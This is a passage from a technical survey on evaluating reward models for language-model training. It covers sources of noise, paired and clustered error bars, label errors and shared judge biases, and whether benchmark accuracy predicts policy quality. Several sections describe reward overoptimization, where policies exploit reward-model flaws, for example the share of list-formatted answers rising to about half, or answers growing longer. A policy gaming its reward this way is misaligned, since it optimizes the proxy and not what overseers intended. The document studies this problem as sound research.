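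Studies disagree about which source of noise is largest, partly because they use "seed" to mean different things. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that random initial weights contribute much less noise than the split into training and test data. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) evaluated one vision-language model three times, without retraining it, and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warns against using these figures to compare models because they leave out item sampling, which it considers the largest source of noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the training of a language model and found that scores moved about twice as much as the ±3.4 points of sampling error on its 1,000-item test. Decoding alone can also matter on very small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations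 of 5 to 15 points across decoding seeds on its tests, one of which has only 30 problems. None of these studies is about reward models, so a researcher who compares reward models should measure both item noise and training noise.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Item noise can be calculated from a single test. Suppose models A and B judge the same 1,000 preference pairs. Both are right on 700 and both are wrong on 180. B alone is right on 70 and A alone on 50, so A has 75% accuracy and B has 77%. Only the 120 pairs on which exactly one model is right affect the difference. With b = 70, c = 50 and n = 1,000,

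gain = (b − c) / n = 2.0 points,

standard error = √[ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / √n = 1.09 points.

The gain divided by its standard error is z = 1.83, and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points. Two equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result just misses significance at the usual 5% level.

A reader who has only the two accuracies must treat the tests as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.91 points and a z of 1.05. This unpaired analysis would need about three times as many pairs to match the precision of the paired one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a free reduction in variance, available whenever two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Readers can run the paired analysis only if a paper publishes its results item by item.

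The same reasoning shows how large a test needs to be. Let d be the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right, and δ the true gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (d − δ²) / δ²

pairs. If d is 20%, a 2-point gain takes about 3,900 pairs, a 1-point gain about 15,700 and a 4-point gain about 970. In the example, d was only 12%, but a true 2-point gain would still have reached significance less than half the time with 1,000 pairs. Small parts of a benchmark can detect only very large differences. On the 160 precise instruction following prompts of RewardBench 2, two models with 20% disagreement would need to differ by almost ten points.

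### Many judgements on few prompts

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. In preference data they often aren't, because one prompt may appear with many answers, paraphrases or annotators. For example, a reward model that misunderstands one of RewardBench's coding problems will probably get it wrong in several of the benchmark's six programming languages.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. Let dᵢ be 1 if only B is right on pair i, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise, and let d̄ be the average. The researcher adds up the deviations dᵢ − d̄ within each prompt before squaring them:

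clustered standard error = (1/n) √[ Σ over prompts (Σ over pairs of that prompt (dᵢ − d̄))² ].

If a prompt's deviations share a sign, they add up and the standard error grows. Miller gives examples for single models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and accounting for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each translated into ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases equivalently, by resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings.

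The human judgements from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, are an extreme case. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions. LMSYS (2023), which released the data, reports 3.3K judgements, and Hanrui's copy of the dataset, *mtbench*, lists 3,355, or about 42 per question.

If every question has m judgements and any two results on the same question have correlation ρ, then n judgements give only as much precision as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones.

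| Correlation within a question | Equivalent independent judgements | Standard error at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,355 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | about 660 | 1.7 points |
| 0.3 | about 250 | 2.7 points |
| 1 | 80 | 4.8 points |

The correlation depends on the reward models being tested, so the researcher has to estimate it. Judgements also cluster by the model that wrote the answer, as well as by question. All the answers come from six models, and a reward model that penalizes the style of one of them may make the same error on dozens of questions. A claim about response shift based on this dataset is therefore based on six answer-writing models, however many judgements there are.

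### Repeating the training run

Paired and clustered standard errors apply only to the two models that were tested, but a claim about a training method also has to hold for other training runs. Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs that scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and another such pair that scored 72.9 and 71.9. These differences are as large as the gains many papers claim. Malik and colleagues don't give the cause, but it is most likely a different random seed.

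The most thorough study of how random seeds affect reward models is *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023). They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data from the training source, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points.

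The reward models differed much more when used for best-of-n sampling. With 16 candidate summaries and the largest models, two reward models chose the same summary 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% of the time if they came from different runs. With 64 candidates, agreement fell to 43% and 26%. Each reward model also overrated the summaries it chose. Choosing the best of 64 raised the average reward from 0.67 to 2.88 when the same model did the choosing and the scoring. Reward models with other pretraining seeds scored the same choices at 2.35, which removes about a quarter of the apparent gain.

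These figures alone do not show that the shift caused the disagreement, because models with equal accuracy can disagree about individual pairs even on familiar data, and they are less likely to pick the same winner when there are more candidates. The evidence from reinforcement learning is more direct because it uses one measure throughout. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank five answers from the language model at intervals during training. Each pair's rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting was weak and the two reward models had different pretraining seeds. The study used T5, an old model, and the largest version had only three billion parameters, but the gap between pairs with the same pretraining seed and pairs with different ones did not disappear as the models grew.

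Most researchers who repeat their training change only the fine-tuning seed. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports gains of 9.8 to 15.2 times the standard deviation over three seeds. But it holds the base model's weights fixed, and these figures are for in-distribution results, where Eisenstein and colleagues found little spread. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) found that ten identically configured reward models disagreed substantially about how much better one answer was than another. All ten shared a frozen base model and differed only in the last layer, so the experiment omits most of what could change in a new training run. Few teams can afford to repeat pretraining, but a team can instead repeat a comparison with several existing base models.

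Averages can also hide variation between seeds. *CaveBench* (2026) tests how well language models reconstruct sequences of events, and compares two preference-training methods, KTO and SimPO. Two KTO runs were only 2.5 points apart overall, but scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 four-event questions. Two SimPO runs had identical overall scores but differed by two points on those questions.

Larger gains can exceed this noise. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the GAPO method raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 33.8% to 38.2%, with standard deviations over three seeds of 1.4 and 0.5 points. The gain is about five times its standard error. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) repeated its entire procedure five times with new preference data each time. The gain on RewardBench 2 was 6.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

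The standard error of a difference should include both training noise and item noise. Suppose the accuracy of each method in the 1,000-pair example varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as it did for the largest summarization models of Eisenstein and colleagues. With one run of each method, this adds 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 points of error to the difference. Including the 1.09 points from the items raises the standard error to √(1.13² + 1.09²) = 1.57, and z falls from 1.83 to 1.3. With five runs of each method, the standard error is 1.2 and z is 1.7. These totals are slightly too high, because the measured spread between runs already includes some item noise. After five runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the items, so labelling more pairs would help more than adding training runs.

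### Labels as a limit on accuracy

More runs and more items do not remove labelling errors. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, independently of the models' own errors, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε.

When 10% of labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 80% and 85% score 74% and 78%, and a perfect model scores 90%. If ε is the fraction of wrong labels, the gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which here reduces it from five points to four. Wrong labels do not change how often the two models choose different answers, so the number of pairs needed to detect the gap is multiplied by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 56% more pairs with 10% of labels wrong and almost three times as many with 20%.

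Even careful judges can prefer the worse answer. The Bradley–Terry model described earlier assumes that judges choose partly at random when two answers are close. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 labels from a model of this kind, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. A reward model whose scores exactly matched the true ones would have only 66% accuracy on those labels.

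Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on human labels. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), experts in dietetics and mental health agreed with one another on 73% of preferences overall, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If the experts were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, two experts would agree 73% of the time, and no model could match a random expert more often than that. If 84% of experts preferred the more popular answer in every pair, two experts would also agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always chose the popular answer would match a random expert 84% of the time. Finding where the ceiling lies in this range requires several labels per pair. On MT-Bench, where *SeaExam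 and SeaBench* (2025) reports 81.5% human agreement without ties, the same calculation gives a range from 81.5% to about 90%.

Similar accuracies are weak evidence that two reward models learned equally well from their data. When *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped training labels in HH-RLHF, a DeBERTa reward model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of them swapped, but the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers had already halved at 16%.

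### Errors that language-model judges share

Labelling errors can bias a comparison as well as add noise to it. For example, a language model that labels a test set may favour the same style in thousands of pairs. A larger test set then measures agreement with that judge more precisely, without removing the bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that GPT-4 agrees with people on over 80% of pairs, about as often as people agree with each other. But GPT-4's errors can still bias a comparison more than human errors do, because different people's quirks partly cancel out.

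Some of this uncertainty can be measured by changing the judge and its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) did this in two applications and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On data from Chatbot Arena, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed while the error from the choice of judge stayed the same.

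Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different judge models. By the clustering formula, ten such judges provide about as much information as three independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above about four. The correlation was higher, at 0.36 to 0.39, for two judges trained from the same base model with different seeds.

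For the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers as accurate or inaccurate, then removed the roughly 30% of items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. This removes many labelling errors, but not those that both models make. They also trained reward models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork, and concluded that Tulu is better for factuality. They may be right, but GPT-4o had also labelled the Tulu data, so some of the advantage could come from the reward models learning GPT-4o's biases.

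Reward models share errors too, so averaging them has the same limit. In the study by Eisenstein and colleagues, averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds raised the win rate of best-of-64 summaries from 85% to 90%, but reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five shared. On a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After the language model was trained against the averaged reward, about half of its answers were lists. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this formally. Adding members to an ensemble brings it closer to their average reward, including any bias they share.

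### Combining results from several shifts

When a paper tests several shifts, how it summarizes the results can determine which method ranks first, as in this invented example.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | **85** | 80 | 70 |
| Shift 1 | **82** | 74 | 68 |
| Shift 2 | **80** | 70 | 66 |
| Shift 3 | 57 | **66** | 61 |
| Mean over shifts | **73** | 70 | 65 |
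| Worst shift | 57 | **66** | 61 |
| Drop from ID to mean | 12 | 10 | **5** |

The mean suits a user who expects to meet the three shifts equally often. Accuracy on the worst shift suits a claim of robustness, though that shift may just have the noisiest labels. The lowest measured accuracy is also biased downwards, just as the highest among several configurations is biased upwards. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of six shifts and each test has 200 pairs, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 66%. The drop in accuracy is the least useful of the three when reported alone. Method C has the smallest drop but is less accurate than method B on every row of data.

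Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of the two preference collections and reported the best run for each. Skywork data gave the higher average over the six domains, 70.5 to 69.4, while Tulu data gave the higher score on its worst domain, 45.0 to 38.1. Neither difference is clear, because the 1.1-point gap between the averages has a standard error of about 1.8 if they are treated as independent, and the worst-domain scores differ by 11 of 160 items. The individual domains are more informative. Tulu data led by 12.9 points on factuality and Skywork data by 16.1 on staying on topic, and both gaps are more than four times their standard errors. A paper should therefore report every shift separately, along with any summary it uses.

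When the claim is that a method helps on new shifts in general, the sample size is the number of shifts tested. Suppose a method gains 4, 3, 1, −1 and 3 points on five datasets, each representing a different shift and large enough that noise from sampling pairs is negligible. The mean gain is 2 points and the standard deviation across datasets is 2, which gives a standard error of 0.9. With only five datasets, the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points. Adding more pairs to these datasets would not narrow this interval.

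### Testing many differences at once

Testing every shift separately also makes false positives more likely. If a method has no effect and a researcher tests it on 20 independent shifts at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value has to be below 1%. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. For the same five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

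Suppose five shifts give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.06 and 0.20. Three are significant without a correction, two with Holm's and one with Bonferroni's. The correction has to count every shift, baseline and metric that could have supported the claim, including those the paper leaves out. Stricter thresholds also require more data. At the 1% level, detecting the 2-point gain from earlier takes about 5,800 pairs instead of 3,900. The calculations are routine. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing many models on many benchmarks, says every method it implements is decades old.

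The claim determines how strict the threshold has to be. A researcher who names one main comparison before seeing any results can test it at the ordinary 5% level. A researcher who claims that a method helps on all five shifts can also test each shift at 5%, because the method has to pass every test and a single lucky result cannot support the claim. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and the tests are independent, a method that truly helps on all five shifts will pass all five tests only 33% of the time.

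## Whether accuracy on shifted data predicts performance in use

Developers need to know whether a language model, called the policy, improves when it is optimized against a reward model's scores. A pairwise test can fail to show this even with clean data, fair tuning and small error bars. Studies of how well accuracy predicts the policy's quality have found correlations from below zero to nearly 0.9.

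### The shift that a reward model causes

The tests described so far use answers collected beforehand. During optimization, the answers shift towards those that the reward model scores highly, including any that it overrates. A new dataset contains such overrated answers only by accident. This response shift matters most in practice, and no dataset collected in advance can fully reproduce it.

Researchers measure how far the policy has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's answers, where π₀ is the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the distance follows from n alone. Let u be the probability that a random answer from the starting policy scores below the chosen one. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower.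 The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Under this density E[log u] is −1/n, so if no scores are tied,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.8 for n = 5, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.0 for n = 405. It does not include the reward model, so two reward models used with the same n move the answers equally far and differ only in the direction they move them.

The standard measurements of what happens along the way are now history, since they used GPT-3 models, but later studies still build on their design. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, from which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the answers with both. The proxy's score kept rising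 with optimization, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. They chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a KL of 4, or n of about 150, and the gain is gone at a KL of 16, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. In this example, best-of-n sampling would become impractical long before it did worse than no optimization. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. However, KL distances are not directly comparable between the two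 methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement or the same damage.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods.

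### Evidence that accuracy predicts the outcome

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Those pairs came from the same source as the training data. Benchmark developers have since asked whether results on more varied data also predict robustness to optimization.

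The first RewardBench consists of pairs in which one answer is worse for what Lambert and colleagues call "subtle, but verifiable reasons", such as a bug or a wrong fact. By late 2024 the best models were close to its ceiling. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Part of the drop comes from the format, because a model that wins each comparison 94% of the time, independently, beats all three wrong answers in an item only 83% of the time. The rest presumably reflects harder items, and perhaps the overlap between RewardBench and some training sets.

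Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict how well a reward model selects answers. They used each of 113 reward models to select one of 16 answers to every prompt from seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. All the answers came from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected. Scores on the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and code especially well.

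*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of over 18,000 answer pairs from 49 kinds of real user requests, labeled by GPT-4. Its rankings of reward models correlated positively with the results of best-of-5 sampling on outside benchmarks for helpfulness and safety, while the first RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly. A stricter version of the RMB test, which requires the reward model to rank one answer above several worse ones, generally predicted these results better than pairwise accuracy did. But the check covered only scalar models, the leaderboard has only eight of these, and best-of-5 sampling moved the policy by a KL divergence of only 0.8.

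Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for each of nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the top-scoring answer to a prompt, as the preferred answer, with another as the rejected answer, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on these pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and three unmodified models.

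This work's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, correlates at 0.77 with the policies' Arena scores. Simple accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor, while measures of whether a reward model ranks 20 chatbots in the right order had almost no predictive value. But there were only nine policies, so the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metric and subject on the same nine policies, so the best correlations are probably somewhat too high.

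### Evidence that it does not

The same experiment counts against the first RewardBench. The table combines RewardBench scores from *Think Twice* (2025) with the Arena scores for the five reward models that appear in both.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 1172 |
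| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 1204 |

Llama scored 1178 before any training, so of the five reward models, only InternLM2-7B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, brought a measurable improvement. Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench and Arena scores for these top models, but in the five rows here it depends on InternLM2-7B alone. The correlation is therefore better evidence that RewardBench could not separate good reward models than that higher scores do harm. InternLM2-7B also preferred the correct program in only 44% of the coding pairs, which is worse than guessing. Evidently a reward model can fail in one domain and still improve a policy that people judge mostly on other things.

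Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicted performance less well when they switched from best-of-n to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. The policy started at an average of 54.1 over nine tasks, and a version trained by DPO on comparable data had reached 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies that performed close to the DPO version. Some of the top-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy because they were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained only on Skywork data and PPO used Tulu prompts.

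These PPO results probably overstate performance in use. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model across a variety of hyperparameters. This oracle selection of the policy hides any decline after the peak. A developer who cannot measure true quality during training would not know when to stop.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same Llama-3 model on the same pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they optimized a policy against the proxy and measured its improvement as a share of the improvement available from optimizing against the gold model. Accuracy had a Spearman rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for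 best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. Because the 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, they provide much less independent evidence than 90 separate pairs of models would.

Results from 2026 are even less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with 13 reward models, chosen for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and ran each combination three times. They used ArmoRM as the gold standard. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they measured accuracy on the prompts used for training. With only 13 reward models, correlations below about 0.55 can't be distinguished from zero, so the exact values mean little. But a correlation as strong as 0.87 should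 have been visible.

*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of their verdicts and the results of RLHF. A score that also considered their stated reasons reached 0.95 on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores track quality overall, but that a higher score does not necessarily give a better policy. In its experiments, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied evaluation through overoptimization, among those who attribute weak correlations to flaws in the reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), however, reports that its test of individual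 users' preferences predicts the results of both best-of-n and PPO better than other benchmarks do.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 (Pearson) |
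| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 (Spearman) |
| *R-Align* | Generative models | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 (Pearson) |

Some of the disagreement is purely statistical. A correlation depends on how much the reward models differ. Suppose accuracy and outcome have a correlation r over a wide range of models, and a second study covers a range only u times as wide, with the same scatter around the same line. Its correlation will be

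r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If accuracy and performance in use have a correlation of 0.87 across a wide range of reward models, the standard formula for range restriction predicts a correlation of 0.51 among models whose accuracies have one-third the standard deviation. The reward models in *R-Align* all had accuracies between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so a weak correlation was likely even if accuracy matters strongly over a wider range. A benchmark can therefore be good at screening out bad reward models while being nearly useless for choosing among the best five.

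The type of error matters too, because overoptimization depends on how highly the worst errors score, and pairwise accuracy measures only how frequent errors are. Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let s be the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. Pairwise accuracy is then ½ + arcsin(√s)/π, and each extra point of score brings s points of true quality on average. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to s = 0.5, or half a point of true quality per point of score. Under these assumptions quality never falls as the score rises, as Gao and colleagues point out. They attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers outside the training distribution, where the link between score and quality weakens. Wen and colleagues also found different outcomes for proxies of similar accuracy, with almost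 no decline in quality under one gold model and a clear decline under another.

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning also use scores differently. Best-of-n uses only their order. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters as well. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, the logit of answer y, which determines its probability, changes at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − V],

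where π(y) is its current probability and V the policy's average score. Suppose one reward model gives three answers scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02. Both rank the answers perfectly and make the same choice in best-of-n sampling, but the second provides a signal a hundred times weaker. Shang and colleagues credit Razin and colleagues (2025) with showing that a low variance of scores across the policy's answers flattens the objective and slows learning. An optimizer that rescales its steps can correct for scores that are uniformly small. It cannot restore a signal on prompts where the scores are flat.

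Because π(y), the probability of answer y, and V, the average reward, both depend on the policy, the same reward model can work well for training one policy and badly for another. An answer that the policy almost never gives has little influence at first, however wrong its score. Shang and colleagues prove a guarantee for such answers, but it weakens exponentially with training time, so a rare flaw could still become dominant in a long training run. An overrated answer also usually doesn't become more likely if its score is still below V.

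Some errors in a reward model even help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a more common mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. Training on the true rewards first moved the policy toward the mediocre answer, where it stalled. Training on a reward that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 moved the policy directly to the best one. They therefore tested a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted outcomes better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

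The choice of test answers also affects how well accuracy predicts performance. Wen and colleagues found that taking the answers from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction, though they had expected it to. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, accuracy predicted performance best when the test pairs contained a very good answer and a middling one. For best-of-n, the best pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one. PPO changes the policy more, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks very good answers.

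### Testing reward models where they disagree

If ordinary pairs contain too few revealing errors, a researcher can search for pairs that contain more. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (January 2026) proposes a procedure for finding them, called PMDC.

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six existing benchmarks, after a language model has rewritten them to reduce overlap with training data.
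2. Collect five answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models.
3. Score every answer with ten reward models and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
4. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models A and B, find the ten pairs of answers with the largest value of |[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|, which gives 450 cases.
5. Have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, choose the better answer in each case. A reward model wins if it agrees with the judge and its opponent does not.
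6. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the wins to obtain a ranking.

The ranking differs substantially from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B comes first and agrees with the judge in 91.6% of its cases. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B comes last with 24.9%, much worse than it does on RewardBench 2. The paper concludes that static benchmarks may overestimate how robust such models are.

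A reward model with an agreement rate of 24.9% can still be right on most pairs. Suppose model A is right on 92% of all pairs and model B on 88%. Both are right on 86%, only A on 6%, only B on 2%, and neither on the remaining 6%. Where they disagree, B is right in two cases out of eight, so an excellent reward model can score 25% against slightly better ones. The ten published agreement rates average 49.9%, as they should if nearly every case has one winner and one loser. That average would be about 50% whether the ten models were all excellent or all poor, because the rates measure how the models compare with one another in these cases.

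The cases are also extreme, because each contest uses only the ten pairs with the largest discrepancies, or 0.1% of the 10,000 possible pairs that five answers per prompt produce. Rescaling affects which pairs these are. If one outlying answer stretches a reward model's range, rescaling shrinks the gaps between its other scores. Its largest discrepancies with a rival will then be pairs where the rival scores one answer much higher and the compressed model scores the other only slightly higher. A model is more likely to be correct when the gap between its scores is large, so the procedure may favour models whose rescaled scores are widely spread.

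The choice of judge is a smaller concern. On 200 of the cases, Claude agreed with two other language models at least 95% of the time and with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. Repeating the procedure five times gave nearly the same ranking. The ranking is therefore reproducible, but nobody optimized a policy to test whether it predicts performance in use.

The available evidence suggests that it is unsafe to use PMDC's ranking to predict results in RLHF. Frick and colleagues' policy scored 1173 after training with the Skywork model that PMDC ranks first, compared with 1178 without training. The same Skywork model came 14th of 19 in RMB. ArmoRM, fifth in PMDC, produced a policy that scored 1189. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B came seventh in PMDC with 37.6% agreement, yet Amazon's Rufus-Air team used it to raise its win rate on hard chat prompts by six points. None of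 these comparisons used the same prompts or policy as PMDC, so they do not refute its ranking.

Optimization also exploits errors that PMDC cannot detect. If all ten reward models overrate lists, they will agree, so no contest will include a pair that exposes the error. PMDC is better suited to finding examples of failure. For instance, it showed that some reward models prefer short answers even when a question calls for a detailed one. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 cases found this way raised its RewardBench 2 average from 56.8 to 59.9, although its score for staying on topic fell by 5.4 points.

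### Which claims need an optimization test

A claim that a reward model ranks existing answers correctly can be tested without optimizing a policy against it. A team might use the model's scores to filter a dataset or choose between two drafts, and accuracy on similar answers measures how well the model does this. Low accuracy can also rule a reward model out. In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, among reward models that matched the policy's lineage, those with the lowest benchmark scores gave the weakest policies, so a method that leaves accuracy near chance can be rejected without training a policy.

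Testing a claim about best-of-n sampling requires many answers per prompt but no policy training. Frick and colleagues provide 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. A researcher can score these answers once with a reward model and plot the true quality of the top-scoring answer for every n up to 32. On the coding prompts, many reward models are already overoptimized within that range, at a KL divergence of at most 2.5, which could not be seen from a single accuracy figure.

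Testing a claim that a method produces better policies under reinforcement learning, or that it resists overoptimization, requires running reinforcement learning. Accuracy on shifted data is at most supporting evidence. The test should show true quality throughout the run, since a method that only slows the policy's movement away from its starting point can look robust at a fixed number of steps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that the KL distance from the initial policy at which true quality peaks depends on how many preference pairs the reward model was trained on. Two methods trained on different amounts of data may therefore peak at different distances, and stopping both at the same KL could favour either one.

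Even then, the result applies to a particular combination of reward model, policy and algorithm. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that such tests are expensive and noisy, and that nobody knows how much their results depend on incidental training choices. It also notes that people usually judge the final policy by the same kind of approval that trained the reward model, so the same error in judgement can affect both training and evaluation. Malik and colleagues advise using the recipe of a high-scoring released reward model to train a new one from one's own policy, instead of downloading the top-ranked checkpoint. That advice assumes the recipe keeps its advantage with a different base model, which a leaderboard of finished models does not test.

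## How published comparisons hold up

Papers on reward models rarely include every safeguard described so far. A missing safeguard does not make a result false, and readers can often estimate from the published numbers how much the omission matters. In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported large OOD gains for their method, GRM, but gave no error bars. Lin and colleagues, in the same year, reported a smaller difference between ordinary reward models and DPO's implicit rewards, with better evidence for it.

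### GRM and its main result

A reward model's new scoring layer starts with random weights. Early in training, its errors push the language model underneath in arbitrary directions and can damage what that model learned before. GRM keeps the original text-generating layer and trains it too, so the representation that both layers share has to remain useful for writing text. The total loss is

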